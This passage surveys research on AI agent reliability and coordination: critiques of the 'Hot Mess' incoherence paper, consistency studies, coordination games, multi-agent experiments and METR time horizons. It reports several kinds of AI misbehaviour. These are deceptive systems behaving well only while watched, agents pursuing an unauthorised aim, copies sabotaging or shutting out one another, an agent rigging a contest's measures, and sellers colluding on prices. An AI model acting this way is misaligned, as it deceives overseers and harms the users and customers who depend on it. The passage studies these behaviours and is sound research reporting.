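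These criticisms of the size results seem right. The abstract says that the effect of size depends on the experiment, but it then emphasises the cases in which larger models did worse. Error-incoherence can also rise without a model becoming more erratic. Suppose a model's code always fails one test and passes another in 90% of runs. Its total error is 1.1 and its error-incoherence is 0.09/1.1, or about 0.08. If a larger model always passes the first test and does no better on the second, its total error falls to 0.1 and its error-incoherence rises to 0.9, because the only mistakes it still makes are occasional ones.

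The result on task length holds up better, and RobertM thinks the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence increases with task length. A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls the result trivially obvious, because everyone makes more mistakes on complex tasks. But mistakes can increase without variance accounting for a larger share of the error. If a harder task lowers the pass rate on a test from 80% to 20%, error rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

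Two further posts question what can be learned from the measure. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models would fit the experiments equally well, so the experiments can't support conclusions about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding on length but says the total combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. For example, two runs of a booking assistant might differ because of an unlucky token early on, a shift to a more careless character, or a deadline that had dropped out of the context. Drawing more samples would help with the unlucky token, but the lost deadline would require better record-keeping.

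Hägele and colleagues write that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail in inconsistent ways, like an industrial accident, than by steadily pursuing a goal their developers did not intend. RobertM's most serious objection is that the experiments would not support conclusions about future superhuman systems even if their results had been clearer.

One commenter suggests the evidence is relevant because a very able system with the wrong goal would know which action best served that goal and would usually take it, so its failures should look alike. Varied failures are therefore some evidence against a hidden goal. RobertM answers that a deceptive system would behave well while people were measuring it. This reply seems decisive for deceptive systems, since a model that recognises the test and answers correctly leaves no errors to analyse. The original argument still has some force for systems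 that aren't hiding anything, but even the commenter who made it describes the paper as extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

Another argument in the comments is that developers will make systems coherent even if increasing their size doesn't, because they want to sell systems that can complete long projects. A system that changed course every few minutes would be of little use for a week's work. This is a good reason to expect total error on long tasks to fall, but most of the remaining error could still be scattered across attempts, leaving users unable to tell which attempt will fail.

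*From drift to hot mess failures* attributes a reply in the comments to the paper's author. Writing for the team, the commenter says that the word "coherence" caused confusion and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what the team measured. The study did not cover other kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The commenter also agrees that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and promises revisions.

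The paper now uses "error-incoherence" where the original abstract said "incoherence". It still predicts that future systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, so the revision addresses the complaint about terminology much more fully than the one about extrapolation. Failures can be sustained and organised. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents had jointly pursued an aim no one had authorised.

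Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, and developers have since replaced the commercial models they tested. The definitions and the 1/E result don't depend on the model, but the measured trends might be different in current models.

### Two years of agent reliability

Comparing models of different ages is a more direct way to check whether inconsistency is shrinking. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in them.

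The study divides reliability into four properties and scores each from 0 to 1. Consistency is how similar repeated runs are in their success, the steps the agent takes, and the time and money it uses. Robustness is whether the agent keeps working when conditions change. To test this, the researchers reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. Predictability is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail. The overall score is the average of these three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

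To measure predictability, they asked each agent how confident it was after it finished a task, and compared the confidence c with the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Suppose an assistant reports 80% confidence in every booking and gets 80% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate, and it scores 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84. But the traveller still doesn't know which tickets to check. For that she needs discrimination, which means the assistant is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An assistant that reported 100% confidence in every correct booking and 0% in every wrong one would score 1.

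Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, and much less than accuracy did. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, but discrimination improved only on the airline tasks and got worse on GAIA in some of the latest models. Most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats. They varied more in handling reworded instructions, which the newest models did modestly better. All of the models still had trouble succeeding at the same task every time.

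Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. The study's scoring may also contribute, because a model that nearly always fails scores as high on outcome consistency as one that nearly always succeeds. For the same reason, users may have benefited even if consistency scores stayed flat over two years.

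The overall finding still matters to anyone delegating work, because many tasks now fall in the middle range, where a model can do them but doesn't always. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that scores drop to between a half and a third when a model must succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one. Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each benchmark and set the temperature to zero where they could, so an assistant in ordinary use could be more or less reliable than their figures suggest. An earlier preprint of the study miscalculated outcome consistency, so its figures for that property may differ from the published ones.

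*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested six models on 19 tasks that required several tools, in 1,140 runs. The models mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied the details they entered. Agents that kept to the same sequence of tools succeeded more often, while variation in the details had no significant relation to success. The study calls that variation benign, but this is an average over many kinds of detail, including search phrases, where a change rarely matters, and booking dates, where it can ruin a trip. How clearly the task was specified affected consistency more than the choice of model did, so a user may gain more from writing a clearer request than from waiting for a better model.

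The order of actions varied more in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, perhaps because their tasks left more room for different routes. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that an agent can behave consistently when it retries one task yet approach different tasks quite differently. In that study, frontier systems were about equally consistent on easy, medium and hard tasks. This finding concerns how similar an agent's behaviour is, while the results of Hägele and colleagues concern how much of its error varies. The two are compatible because an agent can follow its usual routine on a hard task and still reach a different answer each time.

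### Failing the same way every time

A model can also become more consistent by repeating its mistakes. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. GPT-5 submitted a repair in all 250 runs, but only 44% of them passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five repairs failed.

| Model | Runs with a submitted repair | Runs with a successful repair | Bugs with five submitted repairs, all wrong |
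|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Most bugs were fixed in either all five runs or none. GPT-5 failed in 140 runs, and 95 of those failures (68%) were on the 19 bugs it never fixed. If we count each bug as a single test and treat the observed success rates as the true ones, at least 68% of its error was bias, and its error-incoherence was at most 0.32. But five runs are too few to show that a model can never fix a bug, since a model that fixes it 10% of the time will fail in all five runs about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

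Mehta argues that the model misreads the bug report in the same way each time and keeps producing the same wrong repair. The evidence is that GPT-5's failed repairs for one bug shared 36% of their code tokens, compared with 5% for repairs of unrelated bugs. That comparison is weak, because any two attempts at one bug are likely to edit the same file and use the same names. Comparing wrong and successful repairs of the same bug would give better evidence. A shared misreading is still plausible, since at least three of the four models failed in this way on seven of the bugs, and eight bugs went unfixed in every run of every model. But a faulty test that rejects correct repairs would produce the same pattern, and the errors in the airline tasks show that benchmarks can contain such faults.

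Short runs were somewhat more likely to end in these repeated failures (a correlation of −0.26 between run length and repeated failure). This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors vary more in long runs. A model that settles on a wrong interpretation at once will finish quickly and make the same mistake next time. But differences between the models may explain part of the correlation, because GPT-5 averaged about 10 steps and Claude about 53.

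Mehta told GPT-5 and Claude to state their understanding of the bug before editing, and in a separate experiment told GPT-5 to write a failing test first. Neither instruction changed the overall success rate by more than two percentage points, though the number of bugs GPT-5 never fixed fell from 19 to 16 when it wrote a test first.

In another experiment, Mehta repaired the bug before the model started but still gave it the original report. The models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model. An agent that wanted working software would have checked the code, found nothing wrong and left it alone. "It edits the code when it gets a bug report" therefore predicts this behaviour much better than "it wants to fix the bug", although the two descriptions would be almost impossible to tell apart on ordinary bugs.

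These repeated failures limit what a user can infer from agreement between runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require several searches. Depending on the model, answers were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where the model took at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, but only 41% to 65% of the time where it took four or more. Mehta reports that the gap remained after controlling for difficulty, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right so consistently that the relationship disappeared. That model was the most accurate and the most consistent of the four, so accuracy and consistency can improve together.

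Agreement was therefore a useful sign on those questions, and disagreement is a good reason to check an answer on most tasks. But five identical repairs from GPT-5 could all rest on the same misreading of the bug report. All the models in the coding study now have successors, which may well misread fewer reports. Greater consistency would make the remaining misreadings harder to notice.

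## What happens when models have to coordinate with people and with each other

Most of the tests so far gave a model a task alone, but a model that rarely makes mistakes on its own may still be a poor partner. Researchers have tested this, first with simple games and more recently with groups of agents that share a piece of software.

### Taking turns

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models in 1,224 games of ten rounds each. In each round, both players chose one of two options without seeing the other's choice. The prompt gave the payoffs and the results of earlier rounds. All five models are now very old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the experiments separate some skills that are easy to confuse.

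The models did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Akata and colleagues studied most closely, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more in any single round whatever the other player does, so a model can score well without predicting anyone. GPT-4 mostly played this way. After a partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving when told that other players sometimes make mistakes.

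The models did worse in games where the players had to match each other's choices. The main example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. The first number in each cell is the model's payoff and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner chooses football | Partner chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Model chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
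| **Model chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, choosing football in one round and ballet in the next, which gives each player 85 points over ten rounds. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated this way. GPT-4 chose football every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 scored 50 points and its partner scored 35.

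GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, or described the game as a cooking competition, so this was not the kind of inconsistency that irrelevant features cause. A partner who noticed the habit could easily have coordinated with GPT-4 by choosing football every time too, and earned 70 points instead of 35, but the partner would have had to do all the adjusting.

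When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 correctly predicted the alternation from the fifth round onwards, but it did not use these predictions when choosing its own moves. GPT-OSS-20B similarly moved into walls that it had correctly reported.

GPT-4 coordinated better when it was asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. As the first player, it began to alternate from round five and matched the program in 80% of rounds, but as the second player it matched in only 30%. Next, 195 people played GPT-4, which made this prediction for some of them and not for others. Players matched more often and scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes when GPT-4 predicted first. They were also more likely to think that they were playing a person.

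Newer models often reason before they answer, which may lead them to make such predictions unprompted. However, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which uses the same payoffs with models of several generations, still finds that models play more alike in competitive games than in cooperative ones. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise conclude that models vary in their skill at these games and that extra information in the prompt easily changes how they play.

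### Finding words that a partner understands

Two partners can also fail to coordinate when their interests are identical. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One partner described a figure and the other had to pick it out. After each turn, they saw whether the choice was right and swapped roles. Each figure came up five times. People played with other people or with GPT-5, without being told which, and GPT-5 also played with copies of itself.

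| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per description, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 at the end |

Pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 copies both developed conventions. People soon settled on short comparisons, such as "the ice skater". The GPT-5 copies kept writing long descriptions, mostly lists of triangles and angles, but they reused much of the wording and ended up more accurate than people. The mixed pairs improved slowly and were still wrong about 30% of the time at the end.

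Coordination was difficult partly because GPT-5, when speaking to a person, was not significantly more likely to reuse a description after it had worked, as speakers in every other pairing were. People often offered a short name for a figure, but GPT-5 did not adopt it. Lewis thought precedents depend on partners repeating what has worked, and here that mechanism worked only between partners of the same kind.

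In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Its descriptions became about as brief as people's, and it began repeating the ones that had worked. Accuracy rose a little but stayed well below that of human pairs. The researchers suggest that people and models interpret the figures differently, so a comparison obvious to one is less obvious to the other. Abstract shapes may exaggerate this problem, since two partners discussing train times already share most of the words they need. GPT-5 also ran at a low reasoning setting and has since been replaced. Even so, the results show that a partner can seem familiar and be hard to coordinate with, since 59% of the people who played with the more humanlike version thought it was human.

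Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether the same options stand out to models as to people. They gave more than 20 models two sets of multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The aim was to choose the same answer as someone else. The main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they relied too much on options in the middle of a range. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above. More reasoning did not help. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option in a randomly shuffled list.

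Aharon and colleagues also matched models against recorded human choices in a bargaining game. Each player assigned every disk in a set to one of the two players. If they agreed about a disk, its new owner received its value, and if they disagreed, both lost 20% of that value. With the plain prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B each earned about 28.5 points on average. But the people matched with the smaller model earned an average of 18.8, while those matched with the larger one earned 32.0. Comparing only the models' own scores would miss this difference.

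### Groups that share work

When several agents work on one project, each has to anticipate what the others will change. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which Anthropic published on 13 August 2026, describes experiments with groups of the company's own Claude models. Most of the groups consisted of copies of a single model.

Groups did well when the work divided easily. In one experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, but they had instructions to search only the core of each project. Counting only flaws in the core, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group was a useful addition to the separate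 agents. If one agent in such a search misses a flaw, the others can carry on.

In a harder test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The agents submitted changes to a shared code repository, where their changes could conflict with each other. Anthropic measured how many changes ended up in the shared version, and how much of the code in an agent's files was written by other agents.

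| Model | Changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the two oldest models opened 876 and 980 sets of changes but completed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict mainly by keeping to their own files. This is a reasonable way to coordinate, and people do the same when they divide a report into chapters, but it works less well when the chapters depend on one another. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in this test, combined a high merge rate with real sharing of files.

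All the finished games were bad. They were hard to understand and did not run at a speed that suited human players. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. A high merge rate shows that agents can fit their changes together, but the resulting game may still be bad. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working together do much worse than one agent given the same total workload.

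### Why copies act alike

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time and each had to name its branch, a separate working copy of the code. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop", although they could have chosen almost any name. Two agents picked at random would have had the same name at least (18 × 17) / (30 × 29) ≈ 35% of the time. When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other.

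Copies of a model can act alike even though a reworded request or a reordered list can change what the model does. Copies have the same weights, so in the same context they assign the same probabilities to every possible action. If one action is much more probable than the rest, most copies will take it. When the context changes, the probabilities may change too, for all the copies that see the change.

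Suppose two friends each ask a copy of the same assistant to book one of two equally good trains, and the assistant picks the first train in the list 90% of the time. If both copies see the trains in the same order, the chance that they book the same one is

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

If one copy sees the list in reverse, the chance is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Neither friend cares about the order of the list, yet it determines whether they are likely to travel together. If they wanted to travel separately, the reversed list would help them. Likewise, GPT-OSS-120B's habit of picking the first option works as a focal point only if everyone sees the same first option.

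In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how much sameness helps and harms. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. One group of people could give any valid answer, a second earned a reward for matching another player, and a third earned a reward for giving a different answer from another player. The models received similar instructions and answered each question 50 times. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

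| Aim | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ | 4% | 27% | 9% |

When they had to match, copies of the same model succeeded more than twice as often as people did. When they had to differ, the copies failed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Different models coordinating with each other fell in between.

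If a player gives answer i with probability p_i, two copies in the same context agree with probability

A = Σ p_i²

If two copies of a model give the same answer with probability A, they average A points when matching earns one point, and 1 − A when differing does. A model that always gives the same answer has A = 1, so its copies match even when they are rewarded for differing. Choosing uniformly at random among n options lowers A to 1/n, the lowest possible value for copies that choose independently in the same way. This helps them avoid one another but makes it as hard as possible for them to meet.

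Copies of a model agreed more often when the aim was to match and less often when it was to differ, which is some evidence of goal-directed behaviour. Their written reasoning usually described a sensible strategy, such as choosing something obscure in order to differ, but two copies that reason in the same way may think of the same obscure flower. The size of the adjustment varied a lot between models. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85% of the time when trying to match and 12% when trying to differ. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92% of the time when trying to match and 93% when trying to differ, so this model hardly responded to the aim.

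The models could have done better at choosing different answers from each other. When Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature also reduced agreement somewhat, but not by a statistically significant amount, and people were better at choosing different answers even when the models ran at the highest temperatures.

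Similar behaviour causes problems when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system that could handle only a limited number at once. With no other way to coordinate, they all sent requests repeatedly, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. The tactic might have helped a single agent, but it failed because every copy used it. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that "stronger" models can produce worse results for a group when resources are limited.

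Agents can also coordinate at someone else's expense. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents act as competing sellers with the same costs. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Even with no channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. If several rail companies used copies of one model to set fares, travellers might pay more because the copies coordinated.

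Sameness does not explain every failure to divide up a task. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people and older models in a game where each member of a group picks a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The players can't talk, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low and, in some games, by how much. If the total is 20 too low and all three members of a group add 20, the next total will be 40 too high.

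Groups of people typically corrected by about 77% of the error, and groups of models by about 139%. If the total was 20 too low, people would add 15 and end up 5 short, while models would add 28 and overshoot by 8. Some people also made the task easier for the others by keeping their number the same. In large groups that knew the size of the error, 19% of people did this for a whole game, and no model did. People also improved over successive games more reliably than models did. However, some DeepSeek groups were faster than people when the feedback gave only the direction of the error. Differences between partners help only if they lead the partners to act in usefully different ways, and mixing different models did not solve the problem. With numerical feedback, mixed groups of four or more never reached the target within the 15 rounds allowed.

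### Sharing what only one agent knows

A group may need its members to contribute different things to a decision. Suppose four agents are choosing between two hotels. All four know that the first is cheaper and has better reviews, but each also knows a different fact against it, such as building work next door. The second hotel is the better choice given all these facts, but an agent that repeats only the shared ones will support the first.

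Anthropic ran 400 trials of this kind per model, in which groups of four agents discussed a decision and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of trials. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes about 31% of the time (5/16), so groups of some models did worse than chance. We should expect such results when the facts that everyone shares favour the worse option, and groups of people often fail in the same way.

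Making agents trust each other more would let one dissenting report change the group's conclusion, but it would also make the agents easier to mislead. Anthropic also tested agents that had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the false reports became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. The honest reports overlapped enough for the agents to identify the unreliable source, but no one had warned them that there might be one. Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so a model can get better at sharing information without becoming easier to mislead.

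### When agents have incompatible instructions

In the experiments above, the agents in a group mostly had the same instructions. Anthropic also asked three copies of one model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. At most one could succeed. All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with one another's work, sometimes quite aggressively.

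With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, meaning all three agents agreed on how to stop the conflict. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent won by force or did not end within the four hours. The 98% makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some runs one agent shut out the others before agreeing to a truce.

The intentional stance predicts part of this behaviour well, since the agents kept looking for ways round the obstacles to their goals. The older models were much worse at taking the same stance towards each other. A person who found a colleague undoing her work would probably soon wonder whether someone had given him different instructions. Agents that inferred this tended to explain their tasks to each other, repair some of the damage and ask for a human to decide.

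Even a peaceful settlement may surprise the people who instructed the agents. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their tasks. One agent had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The contest ended the conflict, but a user whose agent lost would not get the program she had asked for, and might have wanted it to ask her before agreeing to compete.

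### Telling a model that it is playing itself

An agent might be expected to cooperate more readily with a copy of itself. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this with a game in which two models receive 10 points in each of 20 rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. If a model contributes C points and its partner contributes D, the model earns

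10 − C + 0.8(C + D) = 10 − 0.2C + 0.8D

Each point a model contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.2 points, whatever its partner does in that round. But if the partner is a copy that will make the same choice, the partner's contribution D equals the model's contribution C. The model then earns 10 + 0.6C, so contributing everything is best. The partner's identity can therefore be relevant to a selfish player.

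Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also instructed each model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. Across 100 games for each combination of instructions, telling a model that it was playing itself changed its average contribution by as much as 4 points out of 10.

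When both players were told to be selfish, all four models contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more if they thought they were playing themselves. That is what a selfish player should do if it expects its copy to choose as it does. But when both were told to put collective welfare first, all four contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less if they thought they were playing themselves. It is hard to see why a cooperative player should trust its own copy less than a stranger. Long and Teplica suspect that the models became wary of an opponent as capable as themselves, but the models rarely mentioned this in their reasoning.

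The effect was also fragile. In a second study, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models each round who they were playing, and no longer asked for their reasoning. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point, and some reversed. With selfish instructions and a partner told to put collective welfare first, Sonnet 4 had contributed 3.9 points more when told it was playing itself, but in the second study it contributed 0.3 points less. Since the researchers made all three changes at once, we can't tell which mattered.

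In a third study, four real copies of a model played together. Sonnet 4 with collective instructions contributed up to about 2.5 points more in a round when told that the others were copies, although in the first study the same information had slightly reduced its contributions. In the third study, only seven of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. Ballestero and colleagues also told models that they were playing an identical copy. This had little average effect on how well they matched the copy's choice or chose differently, though models without extended reasoning got better at choosing differently.

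These models are also old, and the game had no real consequences. But a developer who runs several copies of a model has to decide what to tell each one about the others, and the same sentence might make the copies more cooperative under one set of instructions and less cooperative under another.

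## Delegating tasks to a system whose behaviour varies

Most users give one job to one assistant, rather than to a group of copies, and then decide how much of the work to check. Developers usually publish an average success rate, but two assistants with the same average can need very different amounts of checking.

### Average success and repeated success

Suppose a company asks an assistant to make the same ten bookings every week. Assistant A gets each booking right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. Assistant B always gets nine right and always gets the tenth wrong, perhaps because that traveller has an unusual railcard. On average, both get 90% of the bookings right.

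A measure called pass^k separates them. It is the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. For eight attempts, the results are

A: 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

B: (9 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.90

Over eight weeks, the company should expect eight wrong bookings out of 80 from either assistant. B's mistakes are all for the same traveller, so after the first one the company can book his ticket by hand and leave the other nine to B. With A, it has to keep checking all ten bookings each week. B's advantage disappears if nobody notices the first mistake, or if the failing bookings share a feature that nobody can identify.

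Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, use

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, if four of five runs succeed, there are ten ways to choose three runs and four of them avoid the failure, so pass^3 is 0.4. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

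Many published results use the more flattering pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of computer tasks, it succeeded at least once on about 78% of them but every time on only about 36%, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 42% of the tasks.

### Randomness, ambiguity and changing plans

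The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates ordinary desktop software by clicking and typing. To find out why an agent sometimes fails at a task it can do, the researchers changed one possible cause at a time and usually measured success over three runs.

The researchers tested the effect of randomness on three smaller open-weight models by setting the temperature to zero and using routines like Horace He's, which stop other users' requests from affecting the result. This raised pass^3, the share of tasks an agent completes in all three of three runs, from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. The researchers suggest that an agent with no randomness is worse at adapting when the computer behaves slightly differently. All three models still succeeded more often in a single run than in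 all three, so random draws were not the only cause of inconsistency. Giving each agent a fixed plan to follow reversed most of Qwen's loss but otherwise added little.

The larger models could also be sensitive to how the screen looked. After cosmetic changes that didn't affect the task, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be due to chance, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

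Unclear instructions mattered more. "Save the report as a PDF" doesn't specify the file name or folder, so an agent may choose differently each time, while the program that marks the task accepts only one choice. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success. In separate tests, they let agents retry up to five times, telling them that they had failed and, in some tests, what had gone wrong. Finally, they used software to analyse earlier runs and write a plan for later ones, then repeated the process once. The table shows how often all three runs succeeded.

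| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Clearer instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 56% | 67% | 50% |
| Retries, told what went wrong | 63% | 71% | 63% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 65% | 66% | 42% |

Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's pass^3 by 12 percentage points, but its single-run success rate also rose, from 57.6% to 68.1%. The gap between the two measures shrank only from 12.2 points to 10.5, and for Kimi it grew. So the clearer instructions mainly helped agents do tasks they had often been getting wrong, and did much less to make them consistent.

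Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 most. Claude did worse after the first round of planning and had nearly recovered after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks by writing code, and that the software analysing its runs missed some of the effects.

An ordinary user can't expect gains this large, because the researchers could see the marking program when they wrote the clearer instructions, and the retries and plans relied on knowing which attempts had failed. The experiments also don't measure how much each cause contributes to unreliability. The tests without random draws left out the three larger models, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5's or Claude's unreliability comes from randomness.

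### Half the time and four times in five

The evaluator METR reports how reliability falls as tasks get longer. Its "time horizon" is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model is predicted to complete that task with a given probability. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits one curve to a model's results on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and uses it to calculate both the 50% and 80% horizons.

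Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file. Someone who hears that a model can do 12-hour tasks may therefore greatly overestimate how much work they can safely leave to it.

The formula for the horizon at success probability p appears in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

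t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, so the curve is shallow. It predicts success on 56% of eight-hour tasks and 95% of five-minute ones. Extending the curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds.

We shouldn't take that last figure literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks. Even the 80% figure is sensitive to results on short tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon rose to over two hours. Because the curve became steeper, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The uncertainty ranges are also wide, at 5 to 61 hours for the 50% horizon and 27 to 170 minutes for the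 80% horizon.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview is estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts about 17.4 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them about 3.1 hours, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Across the six recent models that Metavert lists, the task length at 80% success is between about a tenth and a quarter of the length at 50%.

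It would be easy to read this gap as a measure of inconsistency, as though a model tossed a coin on every task at its 50% horizon. METR gives a more complicated picture for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, then

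pass^8 = 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.33

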